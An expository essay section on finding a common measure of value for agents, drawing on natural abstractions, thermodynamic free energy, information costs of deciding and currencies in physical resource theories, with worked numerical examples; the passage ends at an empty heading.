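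P(x | s) = (1/Z) P(x) exp[λ(s) · Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ)]

Here P(x) is the probability of x before anyone knows the summary, each fᵢ measures something about part i (or about that part and the ones that directly influence it), λ depends on the summary, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The details affect the exponential only through a sum over parts, which is where additivity is supposed to come from.

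Energy is the standard example. Suppose that each of three molecules can have 0, 1 or 2 units of energy, that nothing else distinguishes these levels, and that the average is 4/7 of a unit per molecule. The maximum-entropy distribution then gives the three levels probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The probability that one particular molecule has 2 units and the others have none is 1/7 × 4/7 × 4/7 = 16/343. The probability that two particular molecules have 1 unit each and the third has none is 2/7 × 2/7 × 4/7, also 16/343. These arrangements are equally likely because their total energy is the same. Someone who knows the total energy therefore can't improve their estimate of the temperature by learning how much each molecule has.

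Wentworth gives two arguments for the conjecture and considers neither complete. One builds on the Telephone Theorem. As information passes outward, an observer's probabilities for the original state become mixtures of the probabilities that someone closer would have. Mixing can't reduce entropy on average, and the quantities it preserves are averages. If everything else becomes as uncertain as possible, the result is a maximum-entropy distribution. Wentworth calls this argument hand-wavy, though he has checked the result on small systems. The argument also doesn't show that the preserved quantity is a sum over parts, because it follows information along a single line and ignores how that information is spread out in space.

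The sum comes from the other argument, in which we repeatedly pick one part of a system and redraw it at random in a way that fits all the other parts. This soon erases information that only one part contains but preserves information that many parts share. In a spinning gear, the motion of a single atom would be lost, but the speed of rotation would remain because it can be worked out from any small patch of metal. Wentworth then applies a generalization of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem from statistics. The original theorem concerns repeated independent measurements of the same thing. Under certain conditions, a summary of fixed size can replace any number of measurements only if the distribution has the exponential form above. With normally distributed errors, for instance, the number of measurements, their sum and the sum of their squares are enough. Wentworth's version allows the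 parts to influence each other, but a few exceptional parts may not fit the form.

This second argument has since run into serious trouble. Applying the theorem requires knowing that the surviving summary is small and that the parts remain only sparsely connected once we know the system's starting state. The proof behind the second requirement turned out to be wrong, and by March 2023, as Jenner and colleagues report, Wentworth thought there was an 80% chance that the whole statement was false. *Distributed Decisions* had used this argument to support additivity, which it called the more restrictive of his two conditions.

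Some small summaries aren't sums. Suppose an assembly line can't start until parts from five suppliers have arrived. The deliveries affect the rest of the factory only through the latest arrival time, which is a maximum. If one supplier delivers an hour earlier, the line may start an hour earlier or at the same time, depending on the other four. The theorem doesn't cover this case because, once we know when the line started, we can infer something about one supplier's arrival time from the others'. For example, if four deliveries arrived before the line started, the fifth must have been the last.

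An agent has to be able to save an amount of a resource in one decision and use it in another, as the earlier example of sunlight and battery charge showed. So even a proof that summaries are sums over parts would not be enough to show that they are resources. For example, the energies of the molecules in two sealed boxes can be added, but that doesn't let anyone use the energy in one box for something in the other.

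### Summaries that nobody can spend

One reader of *Distributed Decisions* objected that resources are things we use up, while the Telephone Theorem selects things that last. The reader suggested, as a partial answer, that using a resource usually means trading it away. After a purchase, for example, the buyer no longer has the money, but the seller can spend it again.

This answer fits some lasting quantities better than others. If a tailor cuts a string to match a customer's, both have a record of the length, and the customer has given up nothing. The energy in a sealed box is more like money, since one half of the box can gain 3 units only if the other half loses 3. The Telephone Theorem doesn't distinguish information that survives by copying from a quantity that survives because every gain is matched by a loss, but only the second could serve as a price.

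The total energy in a box is also a problem for the proposal because, although it lasts, nothing inside the box can change it. The energy in one half can change, but if the box is open inside, the two halves soon even out, and any difference between them would drop out under the theorem. An insulating wall would make the energy of each half last separately, and a valve in the wall would let energy pass from one half to the other. Batteries, fuel tanks and bank accounts similarly hold separate stores that can be drawn on. Under the proposal, there is therefore something to spend only where the world already contains separate stores, and an observer still has to work out which store belongs to which agent.

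Ownership can matter even when the totals are known. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes a group of traders who together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will then trade one for the other depends on how they got there, because different histories leave different traders rich. Suppose Ann always keeps three quarters of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, while Ben always keeps one quarter in Apple and the rest in Google. If Ann has half of their combined wealth, one Apple share trades for one Google share. If she has five sixths of it, one Apple share trades for two Google shares. An observer who recorded only the totals would see the same group demand different prices in what looked like the same situation. *Distributed Decisions* mostly avoids this problem because it assumes all the decision makers share a goal.

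Some summaries are relevant far away even though no action can affect them. Wentworth notes that someone could study the concrete in a shop's walls and learn facts that also hold for the concrete in the factory. He excludes such cases because a resource has to be something that actions can control. But control isn't enough to make a summary a resource. A company can choose which screw thread to use, and its repair shops will need to know which one it chose. The thread is a small summary of a distant decision, but it isn't a resource because the company can't have more or less of it.

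| Summary | Can an action change it? | Do amounts add? | Is more better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items made | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Properties of concrete | No | No | Doesn't apply |
| Choice of screw thread | Yes | No | Doesn't apply |
| Arrival time of the last part | Yes | No | No, earlier is better |
| Number of faulty items | Yes | Yes | No, fewer is better |
| Total energy of a sealed box | Not from inside | Yes | Not settled by the summary |

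Wentworth accepted most of these criticisms. In his reply to the reader, he wrote that resources have to be more than well-preserved summaries, and that they should also meet a condition on control or "ownership" and on additivity. He added that he hadn't established what makes something an action rather than an observation. He also left open the question "conserved over what?", since a summary can last over some distances and times but not others. A block of ice in a hot kitchen, for example, is a useful store of cold for the next hour but not for next week.

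### Later work on natural abstractions

These summaries are part of Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the idea that many different minds will settle on roughly the same simplified descriptions of the world. Two later definitions of a summary don't require a sequence of layers. In the first, the summary is the information that survives the redrawing procedure. In the second, it is the smallest variable that, once known, makes all the parts of a system independent of each other. Jenner and colleagues give informal arguments that the second kind of summary, like the one in the Telephone Theorem, contains only information that survives redrawing.

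Both definitions depend on how we divide the system into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. We can then infer from either particle's position which side the other is on. But if we describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, those two numbers may share no information. Wentworth replied that we have a strong reason to divide the world into small neighbouring regions, because physical influences are local. His critics weren't convinced that this is enough, because physicists often find it reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass.

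Wentworth and David Lorell later developed natural latents, variables that make the parts of a system independent and can also be worked out from any one part. Their results allow both conditions to hold only approximately in a finite system, which partly answers the objection about infinite limits. But neither condition requires the variable to be additive or anyone to own it. For example, the temperature of a cup of tea is approximately a natural latent, since any spoonful reveals it, but combining two cups at 60 °C does not produce tea at 120 °C.

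*Natural Abstraction* formally links natural abstractions to incentives to seek power, the subject of the theorems in the previous section. It also gives examples in which strong natural abstractions exist, don't exist, or exist only at some levels of capability. In some cases the abstractions at different sizes are unrelated. If that happens in a world with both bacteria and firms, a summary that works as a measuring stick for one may be useless for the other.

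### How the proposal fares on the five criteria

The proposal does best on the third criterion, since someone with the laws of a simulated world could in principle search for quantities that keep their value from layer to layer. The search would also require a probability distribution, a division into parts and a level of precision, but it needn't depend on human concepts. One example, from a discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that energy is conserved even in parts of the universe that no human will ever see.

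The result on the fourth criterion is mixed. The definition of a summary doesn't mention agents, but Wentworth uses summaries that connect *decisions* and that *actions* can control. If those words cover any physical event with distant effects, weather counts as making decisions. Otherwise, the observer has to locate the agents before looking for their resources.

The proposal is more promising on the fifth criterion, because it explains why observing what a system gives up should be informative. When a quantity is the only link between two decisions, an agent that trades it at inconsistent rates is probably wasting it, whatever else the agent wants. That inference needs additivity, the second criterion, which for now an observer would have to check case by case, though this is easy for items in a warehouse.

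The argument doesn't address the first criterion, that more is better. A summary can matter everywhere and add perfectly without more of it being better, as the count of faulty items shows. Reversing the sign fixes that case, but only for someone who already knows that the company dislikes faults. Similarly, the air in a warm room contains a lot of energy, and amounts of energy add, but a machine at the same temperature as the air can't run on it.

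## Free energy as a resource and as the cost of deciding

The total energy of the world can't serve as a measuring stick because nothing in the world can change it. When a car burns a tank of petrol, the total stays the same, but most of the petrol's energy ends up in warm air and warm tyres. The car does use up free energy, which is the part of a system's energy that can still do work in its surroundings.

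Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, gives the example of two tanks of gas, one hot and one cold. Suppose that warming either tank by one kelvin takes 1 kilojoule, and that the tanks start at 400 and 225 kelvins. If they touch, both end at 312.5 kelvins and produce no work. If an ideal heat engine runs between them, both end at 300 kelvins and the engine delivers 25 kilojoules of work. Letting the tanks touch wastes those 25 kilojoules, even though it leaves the total energy unchanged.

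For a system with energy E and entropy S, in surroundings at a fixed temperature T, the Helmholtz free energy is

F = E − TS

*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) attributes the subtraction to our ignorance of the molecules' exact positions and speeds. If all the molecules in a box move to the left, they can drive a turbine. If they have the same energy but move at random, we can't turn all of it into work. A system that goes from free energy F₁ to F₂ can deliver at most F₁ − F₂ of work.

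Free energy is closely related to the bits of optimization discussed earlier. Let Q be the equilibrium distribution, the one a system settles into if we leave it in its surroundings. It gives each state x a probability proportional to exp(−E(x)/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

F(P) − F(Q) = kT ln 2 × D(P‖Q)

for any other distribution P. The free energy above equilibrium is therefore a number of bits multiplied by a fixed amount of energy per bit. Bits of optimization had the problem that somebody had to choose the reference distribution, and here the surroundings supply one.

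The three-level molecule from the previous section shows how far this quantity can differ from energy. Its equilibrium probabilities were 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 for 0, 1 and 2 units of energy. Each extra unit halves the probability, so one unit equals kT ln 2.

| State of the molecule | Average energy, in units | Most work it can do, in units |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to be in the lowest level | 0 | 0.81 |
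| Certain to be in the middle level | 1 | 1.81 |
| Certain to be in the highest level | 2 | 2.81 |
| At equilibrium | 0.57 | 0 |

A molecule with no energy can do some work by drawing heat from its surroundings, while one at equilibrium with its surroundings can do none, even though it has energy. A block of ice can be used to do work in a warm room for the same reason.

### What a bit is worth

The energy per bit comes from a simple calculation. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, imagine a single molecule in a box, which represents 1 if it is in the top half and 0 if it is in the bottom half. To set the bit to 1, a piston pushes the molecule into the top. If the piston reduces the volume to a fraction p of what it was, while the temperature stays the same, the work is

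W = −kT ln p

With p = ½ this is kT ln 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit always takes at least this much energy.

The limit applies only to bits whose value is unknown. Ebtekar imagines a computer with a reserve of zeros, which works like a battery, and a reserve of random bits. Changing a known bit to another known value doesn't drain the battery, because the computer can flip the bit if necessary. To replace a random bit with a zero, the computer takes a zero from the battery and puts the random bit in the other reserve. Replacing a known bit with a random one does the reverse and recharges the battery. None of these operations loses any negentropy.

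Computers lose negentropy when they treat bits they could have computed as if they were random. A long calculation fills the memory with intermediate results, which all follow from the input. Reversing the calculation would clear them without losing negentropy, but that can take about as much computing again, so computers usually erase them, which releases heat. Practical methods of erasing can lose even more. Ebtekar describes one that resets a transistor by letting it settle into a low-energy state. To keep errors below one in 2⁵⁰, this method has to lose at least 50 bits' worth of free energy when the transistor starts in the high-energy state.

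These amounts are tiny. Ebtekar considers a 125-terabyte tape of random data with an exact copy elsewhere. At room temperature, the tape's 10¹⁵ bits can provide about 3 microjoules of work, enough to lift a one-gram paper clip by 0.3 millimetres. To get this energy, someone would use the copy to turn every 1 on the tape into a 0, then let the blank tape become random again while it does work. Without the copy, the tape can't be used as fuel, because its bits are already as random as they can be.

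The meaning of the data on a tape doesn't affect the tape's value as fuel. A tape of medical records, compressed until it looks random, has the same fuel value as a tape of noise, 3 microjoules. This value differs from the tape's value to the hospital. To use free energy as a measuring stick, an observer needs to know only how much of it an agent gives up. If the hospital runs a one-kilowatt generator for ten hours to save the tape, it gives up 36 megajoules, about 12 trillion times the tape's fuel value, and an observer can infer something about what the hospital wants.

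The tape also shows when negentropy fails to add. For two systems A and B, writing J for negentropy and I for mutual information,

J(A and B) = J(A) + J(B) + I(A; B)

Neither tape has any negentropy by itself, but together they have 10¹⁵ bits. A second copy of a blueprint adds almost nothing, whereas the second tape is what makes the pair usable as fuel. Similarly, if Ann has the hot tank and Ben has the cold one, and neither has anything else to exchange heat with, neither can get any work. The 25 kilojoules are available only by using both tanks together. Free energies add when the systems are independent and share the same surroundings.

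### Whose knowledge should count

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard described an engine that makes the role of knowledge clearer. A box containing one molecule is at the temperature of its surroundings, and someone slides a wall into the middle. A person who knows that the molecule is on the left can attach a weight so that the molecule lifts it while pushing the wall to the right. This reverses the piston calculation and gives kT ln 2 of work, drawn from the heat of the surroundings. A person who doesn't know which side the molecule is on can't do better, on average, than leaving the wall alone.

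Partial knowledge gives part of the work. Suppose a detector names the correct side nine times in ten. The best plan is to move the wall until 90% of the box is on the side the detector named. When the detector is right, the molecule expands from half the box to 90% of it, which yields kT ln 1.8, or 0.59 kT. When the detector is wrong, the wall squeezes the molecule into 10% of the box, which costs kT ln 5, or 1.61 kT. The average gain is

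0.9 × 0.59 kT − 0.1 × 1.61 kT ≈ 0.37 kT

This equals kT ln 2 times the 0.53 bits of mutual information between the detector and the molecule. Someone who trusts the detector too much gets less. On average, a person who is 99.9% sure of it and moves the wall accordingly gets almost nothing, and a person who is 99.99% sure loses 0.23 kT each time.

The detector in Szilard's engine has to store its result, so the engine doesn't produce work from nothing. If the detector's memory starts blank, the result uses up a blank bit, and clearing the memory for the next round takes at least as much work as the engine produced. Ebtekar makes the general point that copying a bit requires a blank bit to copy it onto, so knowledge comes from negentropy.

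If the work available from a box depends on what its user knows, an observer of a simulated world has to decide whose knowledge to use. The observer knows the exact state of every molecule, so by their own knowledge nothing has any entropy, and warm air is as good a fuel as petrol. Using the agent's knowledge would give more sensible numbers, but the observer would first have to find the agent and work out what it believes, which the definition was supposed to avoid.

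A better answer is to treat knowledge as a physical correlation. The detector's memory and the molecule share 0.53 bits whether or not we call anything in the box an agent, and the formula for J includes those bits. The formula also accounts for losses that we would miss by examining each part of the world separately. In Ebtekar's example, Alice and Bob remember the same inside joke, which each stores as a copy of the same random data. If Bob forgets it while they are apart, the pair must lose negentropy, even if neither of them loses any alone. But an observer still needs a probability distribution over states, and has to group the molecule with the right memory.

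Ebtekar prefers algorithmic entropy, which doesn't need a probability distribution. The algorithmic entropy of a state is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. The choice of programming language changes this length by only a fixed amount, which matters little for large systems. This definition makes entropy a property of the state itself, although no program can calculate it in every case.

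Even an objective measure of negentropy can overestimate what a particular agent can use. Suppose someone fills a tape with 10¹⁵ bits from a good cipher with a 256-bit key. A short program that contains the key can print the whole tape, so the tape has almost no algorithmic entropy and counts as nearly 3 microjoules of free energy. An agent without the key can't tell the tape from random bits, and so can't use that energy, unless it has time to try up to 2²⁵⁶ keys.

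### Paying to decide

Working out what to do also uses resources, so an agent may be right to settle for a choice that isn't the best. Ortega and Braun point out that an antelope that considered every possible escape route would be eaten before it finished. In their theory, an agent has a default distribution p₀ over its options, which describes how it would behave without thinking. It changes this to a new distribution p, chosen to maximize

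Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) D(p‖p₀)

The first term is expected utility. The second is the cost of moving away from the default, with the KL divergence measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A nat costs 1/β units of utility, so a high β means that thinking is cheap. The best distribution is

p(x) = p₀(x) exp[βU(x)] / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the net value it achieves is (1/β) ln Σ p₀(x) exp[βU(x)].

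The KL divergence follows from three axioms about the cost of narrowing down the possibilities. First, the cost is a real number that depends only on how probable the remaining possibilities were. Second, costs add across steps, so halving the possibilities twice costs the same as cutting them to a quarter at once. Third, reaching a less probable result costs more. Because probabilities multiply across steps while costs add, the cost must be a logarithmic function of probability.

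Take an agent with two options, worth 1 and 0, which it would choose equally often by default. With β = 1, it chooses the better option with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. The information cost is

0.73 ln(0.73/0.5) + 0.27 ln(0.27/0.5) ≈ 0.11 nats

so the net value is 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62. Without thinking, the agent would get 0.5. If it made sure of the better option, it would have to pay ln 2, or 0.69, and would keep only 0.31, which is worse than tossing a coin.

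| β | Probability of the better option | Information used, in nats | Cost, in utility | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

This is a problem for the coherence tests in earlier sections. If the agent with β = 1 faces the same choice twice, its two choices differ about 39% of the time. An observer who ignored the cost of deciding would conclude that the agent had no stable preference or was wasteful, although it is doing as well as it can.

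The agent chooses the better option e times as often as the other, so an observer who knows the default and β can work out how much better it is, not just that it is better. But β and U appear in the choice rule only as a product, so an agent with utilities of 2 and 0 and β = ½ behaves in exactly the same way. An observer who doesn't know β therefore can't tell whether an agent has strong preferences or gives up little utility to deliberate.

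Measuring the energy the agent uses to make decisions could separate the two. Suppose the agent uses 10 joules per nat and β = 1. The agent then treats 10 joules as worth one unit of utility. This gives the utility function an outside scale, as a measuring stick should, but only if the observer knows the default distribution and can tell how much of the agent's energy use goes into deciding.

A decision can take far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. Ortega and Braun compare the molecule with a coin, a door and a train, each of which can also represent one bit. Setting any of them takes the same amount of information, but turning a train around takes far more work than moving a molecule. At kT per nat, the 0.11 nats in the example would require less than 10⁻²¹ joules, and no known theorem connects that figure with the 10 joules that a real device might use. Gottwald and Braun warn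 that the free energies in models of decision-making are only vaguely inspired by free energy in physics, and share its name mainly because the formulas look alike.

The first axiom is also doubtful as a description of thinking, because it makes the cost depend only on how much the probabilities change. Suppose someone has to press one of two buttons, depending on whether the smallest prime factor of a 500-digit number ends in 3. If both buttons are equally likely by default, the theory's cost for choosing correctly is at most 0.69 nats, whether the person works out the answer or reads it off a card. Finding the factor could take years of computing, so an observer would need a different β for each kind of problem.

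### Reading utility from probabilities

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, had earlier applied almost the same three axioms to utility:

- Utility is a real number.
- Utilities add, up to a constant. The utility of coffee and a croissant is the utility of the coffee plus that of a croissant for someone who already has coffee.
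- An event has a higher utility if and only if the system makes it more probable.

If we also assume that utility depends only on probability, these imply that U = α log P + c, where α is positive and c is any constant. As in the cost of deciding, the logarithm appears because it turns products of probabilities into sums of utilities.

The second and third axioms resemble Wentworth's two conditions for a measuring stick, that amounts add and that more is better, but they apply to what the agent gets rather than to what it gives up. An observer who uses the axioms does not need to see the system give anything up, and treats whatever it usually does as what it wants.

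This brings back the problem of the rock, which again gets its highest utility from staying where it is. The three-level molecule is most often in its lowest level, so it "prefers" that level, and its utility function is just its energy with the sign reversed. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, assume that the decision-maker can freely choose its own probabilities, which would exclude the molecule. But an observer with only a physical description can't tell which systems have this freedom.

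The cost of leaving a default is more useful here than the axioms for utility. In the 2011 version, the gain in utility minus the information cost equals the work needed to change a physical system's state, as long as the conversion factor stays constant. A rock at equilibrium with its surroundings never leaves its default, so it does no work. An agent that keeps itself away from equilibrium has to keep doing work, and an observer can compare how much it does for different results.

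### Value as progress per unit of a resource

A theory from June 2026 makes the resource part of the definition of value. Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce physical resource into progress toward its goal. The agent divides an amount E of the resource among several activities, and each activity i has a weight kᵢ for how much it contributes to the goal. Qian proves that, under three axioms, the value of putting eᵢ into each activity is

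V = Σ kᵢ ln eᵢ

The axioms are that each activity has diminishing returns, that the values of independent activities add, and that measuring the resource in different units changes V only by a constant. The last axiom largely determines the form of V. If multiplying e by a given factor adds the same amount to an activity's value wherever e starts, then the slope of the value must be k/e, so the value is k ln e, up to a constant.

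If the law holds, the agent does best by dividing the resource in proportion to the weights, so the division directly reveals its goals. An agent with 12 units of energy and weights of 2 and 1 should use 8 units on the first activity and 4 on the second. An observer who sees this can conclude that the first activity matters twice as much to the agent.

Qian's reason for the third axiom, that no unit of the resource is special, doesn't justify an axiom this strong. Utilities can be multiplied by a positive number as well as shifted without changing the agent's choices, and if we allow both, functions other than the logarithm also qualify. An agent whose value is Σ kᵢ√eᵢ also has diminishing returns, and it divides the resource in the same proportions whatever the units. With weights of 2 and 1, it spends 9.6 and 2.4 units, so an observer who assumed a logarithm would infer weights in the ratio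 4 to 1, not 2 to 1.

Qian has another argument for the logarithm, which applies when an agent reinvests what it gains. Its resources then multiply from round to round, and the logarithm of the multiplier determines long-run growth, as John Kelly proved for gambling in 1956. Perceiving the world through some channel can increase the agent's growth rate by at most the mutual information between the world and what it perceives. Qian says this result generalizes Kelly's work.

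The numbers match those of Szilard's engine. Suppose a gambler bets on a fair coin at even odds and has a detector that is right nine times in ten. The best plan is to put 90% of the money on the side the detector names and 10% on the other. The money then grows by 0.37 nats per round, or about 45%. A gambler who is 99.99% sure of the detector, and divides the money accordingly, loses about 20% per round. In general, the growth rate is

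D(q‖r) − D(q‖p)

where q gives the true probabilities, p the agent's beliefs and r the beliefs implied by the odds. Qian calls the subtracted part dissipation, by analogy with waste heat.

Information and growth don't add across agents the way ordinary resources do. Two agents that each see everything, and each bet their own money at fixed odds, have growth rates that sum to more than the information in the world they both observe. An earlier version of the paper claimed this was impossible for any group of agents, but Qian withdrew the claim. The corrected limit applies to agents that pool both their money and their information.

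Qian tested the link between information and growth on ten small language models, each with three kinds of classification task. On held-out questions, growth rose by about 0.94 nats per extra nat of mutual information. Qian calculated the growth by applying the betting formula to the models' answers, so the models never had their own energy to use. A related measurement, called value per joule, divides information by seconds of computing rather than joules. The tests therefore support the link between accuracy and growth, but they don't show that free energy is the right resource.

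This isn't presented as a result of the theory either. The resource can also be computing power, money or attention, and free energy is described as the natural physical candidate. Qian describes the resource as conserved, which is true of energy but not of free energy. The logarithmic law doesn't require conservation, only a fixed amount to divide. The result about growth is harder to apply to free energy, because free energy can't multiply in a closed system. An agent can increase its supply only by taking more from outside, as animals do when they eat.

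Qian also excludes all-or-nothing goals, goals that an agent can fully satisfy, and a taste for risk. The theory's main limitation for the measuring-stick problem is that it starts with an agent, a goal and a resource, so it shows how an observer could use a measuring stick but not how to find one.

### Free energy in an unfamiliar physics

A simulated world might have nothing we would recognize as energy or temperature. Ebtekar proves a version of the second law of thermodynamics that needs neither. It applies to certain cellular automata, which are worlds made of a grid of cells that all follow the same local rule. Each update includes some randomness, which represents details too fine to record. The rule must also leave unchanged some reference distribution π under which the cells' contents are independent. For any region of such a world, the KL divergence of its state from π can't increase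 except by flowing in across the region's boundary. Ebtekar calls this the Resource Law because a region can gain more of this quantity only by taking it from elsewhere.

That makes free energy the most promising candidate so far for the third and fourth criteria. The definition mentions no agents, and a program could look for π in the rules of the world and then calculate the divergence region by region. The program would also need a probability distribution for the starting state and a choice of how finely to record the cells. The choice of how finely to record them can't be avoided. If the underlying laws are deterministic and reversible, they only shuffle the exact states, which leaves the entropy of the whole unchanged, so the resource is used up only in a description that leaves out some of the detail.

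Some worlds have no such resource. In Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, certain patterns cannot arise from any earlier pattern. Any distribution that the rules leave unchanged must give those patterns zero probability, so their divergence from it is infinite. Yet people have built computers inside the Game of Life, so it could presumably contain agents too. An observer would have to look for some other quantity that those agents can run short of, perhaps empty space.

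Even in our own world, free energy doesn't fully meet the first criterion. Petrol is useful to a driver in the car's tank but dangerous on the garage floor. The hydrogen in a glass of water could release an enormous amount of energy by fusing into heavier elements, but no bacterium can use that energy. Free energy matters to an agent only if the agent can use it through the processes available to it, so calculating the relevant amount requires a list of those processes. Money avoids this difficulty because a buyer can usually exchange it for whatever form of energy they can use.

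### Waste without incoherence

An agent that uses more free energy than the minimum need not be incoherent, because it may gain something else it cares about, such as time. The heat engine between the two tanks delivers the full 25 kilojoules only if it runs infinitely slowly, so an agent that wants the work by a certain time has to accept less. An ambulance burns more fuel by driving fast, and a computer that uses free energy to erase its intermediate results saves the time it would take to reverse the calculation. None of these choices is wasteful in the sense of the coherence theorems, because no alternative gives the same result just as soon with less free energy.

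The theorems apply to how an agent trades free energy against time, not to how much free energy it dissipates. Suppose a driver burns an extra litre of petrol to save ten minutes on one trip, but refuses to burn an extra half litre to save ten minutes on another. If the minutes matter equally on both trips, the driver could have saved the same time with half a litre less. Measuring only the engine's efficiency wouldn't reveal this.

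Efficiency doesn't imply goals either. A planet in orbit loses almost no free energy, and a rock at the temperature of its surroundings has very little free energy to lose.

An agent can also be incoherent while wasting almost no free energy in the physicist's sense. If the pizza buyer in the first section paid with charged batteries instead of dollars, three swaps would leave the buyer with the original pizza and three fewer batteries. But the batteries would still hold their charge, so the world as a whole would have lost almost no free energy. An observer would have to know which batteries belonged to the buyer to see the loss.

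## When convertible goods have a common currency

Physicists have a general method for building what they call a resource theory from a list of available processes. They first fix which operations are free, meaning that anyone may perform them as often as they like, and then ask which goods those operations can turn into which others. A → B means that some free operation turns A into B. Doing nothing turns A into A, and if A → B and B → C, then A → C. The arrows therefore put the goods in an order, though some pairs may have no arrow in either direction.

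In one well-known case, two distant laboratories can do anything to their own particles and talk by telephone, but can't send each other particles. These operations can't create entanglement, a kind of quantum correlation, between the laboratories. This makes Bell pairs valuable. A Bell pair is two maximally entangled particles, here one in each laboratory. With enough Bell pairs, the laboratories can prepare any shared state. If a courier could carry particles between the laboratories, a Bell pair would be worth no more than the trip.

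Krämer and del Rio (2016), in *Currencies in resource theories*, ask when some goods can serve as money for the rest. Their answer generalizes work by Lieb and Yngvason (1999), in *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, which constructs entropy from an order of the same kind. Both papers give conditions for a common scale of value without referring to anyone's goals, though neither connects these conditions to the measuring-stick problem.

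### Buying and selling prices

Under Krämer and del Rio's definition, a currency is a set of goods that meets two conditions.

- Order: for any two goods in the currency, a free operation turns at least one into the other. We can then give each a value, so that C → C′ exactly when Val(C) is at least Val(C′).
- Universality: for every good A that we want to price, free operations can turn some amount of currency into A, and can turn A into some amount of currency, possibly worth nothing.

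Each good then has a buying price and a selling price:

Cost(A) = the smallest Val(C) for which C → A

Yield(A) = the largest Val(C) for which A → C

Suppose a village stores energy as charge in batteries, as hydrogen in cans, and as water in a raised tank. Its machines can turn 3 units of charge into a can of hydrogen, and a can back into 2 units of charge. They can use 5 units to fill the tank, and get 4 back by letting the water run down through a turbine. The village can throw away any resource without using up others. Charge then meets both conditions.

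| Good | Cost, in charge | Yield, in charge |
|---|---|---|
| One can of hydrogen | 3 | 2 |
| Two cans of hydrogen | 6 | 4 |
| A full tank | 5 | 4 |

The village can turn a full tank into a can of hydrogen, because the tank yields 4 units of charge and a can costs 3. It can't turn one can of hydrogen into a full tank, because it could then get a full tank for 3 units of charge, and the minimum cost of a full tank is 5. In general, a free operation never increases the cost or the yield of what it acts on.

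You can't tell from the prices whether two cans can be converted into a full tank. Two cans sell for 4, which is too little to buy a full tank, but neither the cost nor the yield would increase. The conversion is possible only if the village has a hydrogen engine that can fill the tank using two cans, and the prices in the table are the same whether or not it has one.

A good's cost can't be lower than its yield. If a can cost 3 units of charge and sold for 4, the machines could turn 3 units into 4, and the values would no longer match the order. Krämer and del Rio call a currency tight for a good when the good's cost equals its yield and some amount of the currency can be exchanged for it in both directions. Among such goods, A → B exactly when A costs at least as much as B. Work is a tight currency in equilibrium thermodynamics if every change can run reversibly, but most quantum resource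 theories have no known currency that is tight for everything.

The gap between the prices limits what an observer can infer from choices. Suppose a villager gives up a can of hydrogen for a loaf of bread, but refuses to pay 1 unit of charge for an identical loaf. The villager could have sold the can for 2 units, paid 1 for the bread, and kept the other. If the refused price had been 3 units, the trade would not be clearly wasteful, since the can would have sold for only 2. The observer can call the villager wasteful only if the choices imply a price for the can below 2 or above 3, so the test gets weaker as the gap widens.

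A currency also partly explains why more should be better. An agent can do everything with a larger amount that it could with a smaller one, because a free operation turns the larger into the smaller. More currency therefore never hurts an agent whose goals concern only the goods that the currency can be converted into, and enough currency can be converted into any of them. This depends on free disposal, which isn't possible for petrol on a garage floor.

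### Prices that don't depend on the wallet

To add up payments, we need to keep the currency alongside other goods and spend it without disturbing them. Krämer and del Rio call this independence. Charge in a separate battery is independent of the water in the tank. If the water were itself the currency, spending it would empty the tank. Given independence, the balance of an exchange is the most currency that someone can gain by turning A into B:

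Balance(A → B | C) = the largest Val(C′) − Val(C) for which A and C together can become B and C′

A negative balance is a price. The balance can depend on C, the money in the wallet at the start. For example, a shop may offer a rich customer a discount, or someone with only large notes may overpay because the seller has no change. A currency is fair if the balance doesn't depend on the wallet, provided that the wallet contains enough to make the exchange.

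Fairness is closely related to additivity. The definition of a currency would let us assign values of 1, 4 and 9 to 1, 2 and 3 units of charge, since these numbers have the right order. But a can of hydrogen would then cost 9 to a villager with 3 units, and 16 − 1 = 15 to a villager with 4. Counting each unit equally removes the difference. For a fair currency,

Balance(A → B) ≥ Yield(A) − Cost(B)

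apart from arbitrarily small amounts, with equality if the currency is tight for both goods. Turning a full tank into a can of hydrogen leaves at least 4 − 3 = 1 unit of charge. A machine that made hydrogen directly from falling water might leave 2. It couldn't leave 3, because the can and the charge would then sell for 5, and a full tank sells for only 4.

Some goods cannot be priced in the ordinary way. Krämer and del Rio give the example of a house with a reliable tenant, which brings in rent every month and remains afterwards, so turning the house into itself has a positive balance. With a fair currency, one such good would let people create as much money as they liked, so they call it a Midas resource. If extra money never makes an exchange more expensive but may make it cheaper, the theory can contain such a good only if buying it and keeping enough money to operate it takes nearly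 the highest value the currency can reach.

Goods like this are common. Suppose a solar panel costs 10 units of charge, and sunlight and waiting are free. A villager with 10 units can buy a panel and wait until it has produced 1,000, so all amounts from 10 to 1,000 must have the same value. To restore the scale, an observer would have to count time or sunny ground as a good too. Anyone looking for a currency among algae would face the same problem, because algae also live on a steady supply of light.

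### Goods that nobody knows exactly

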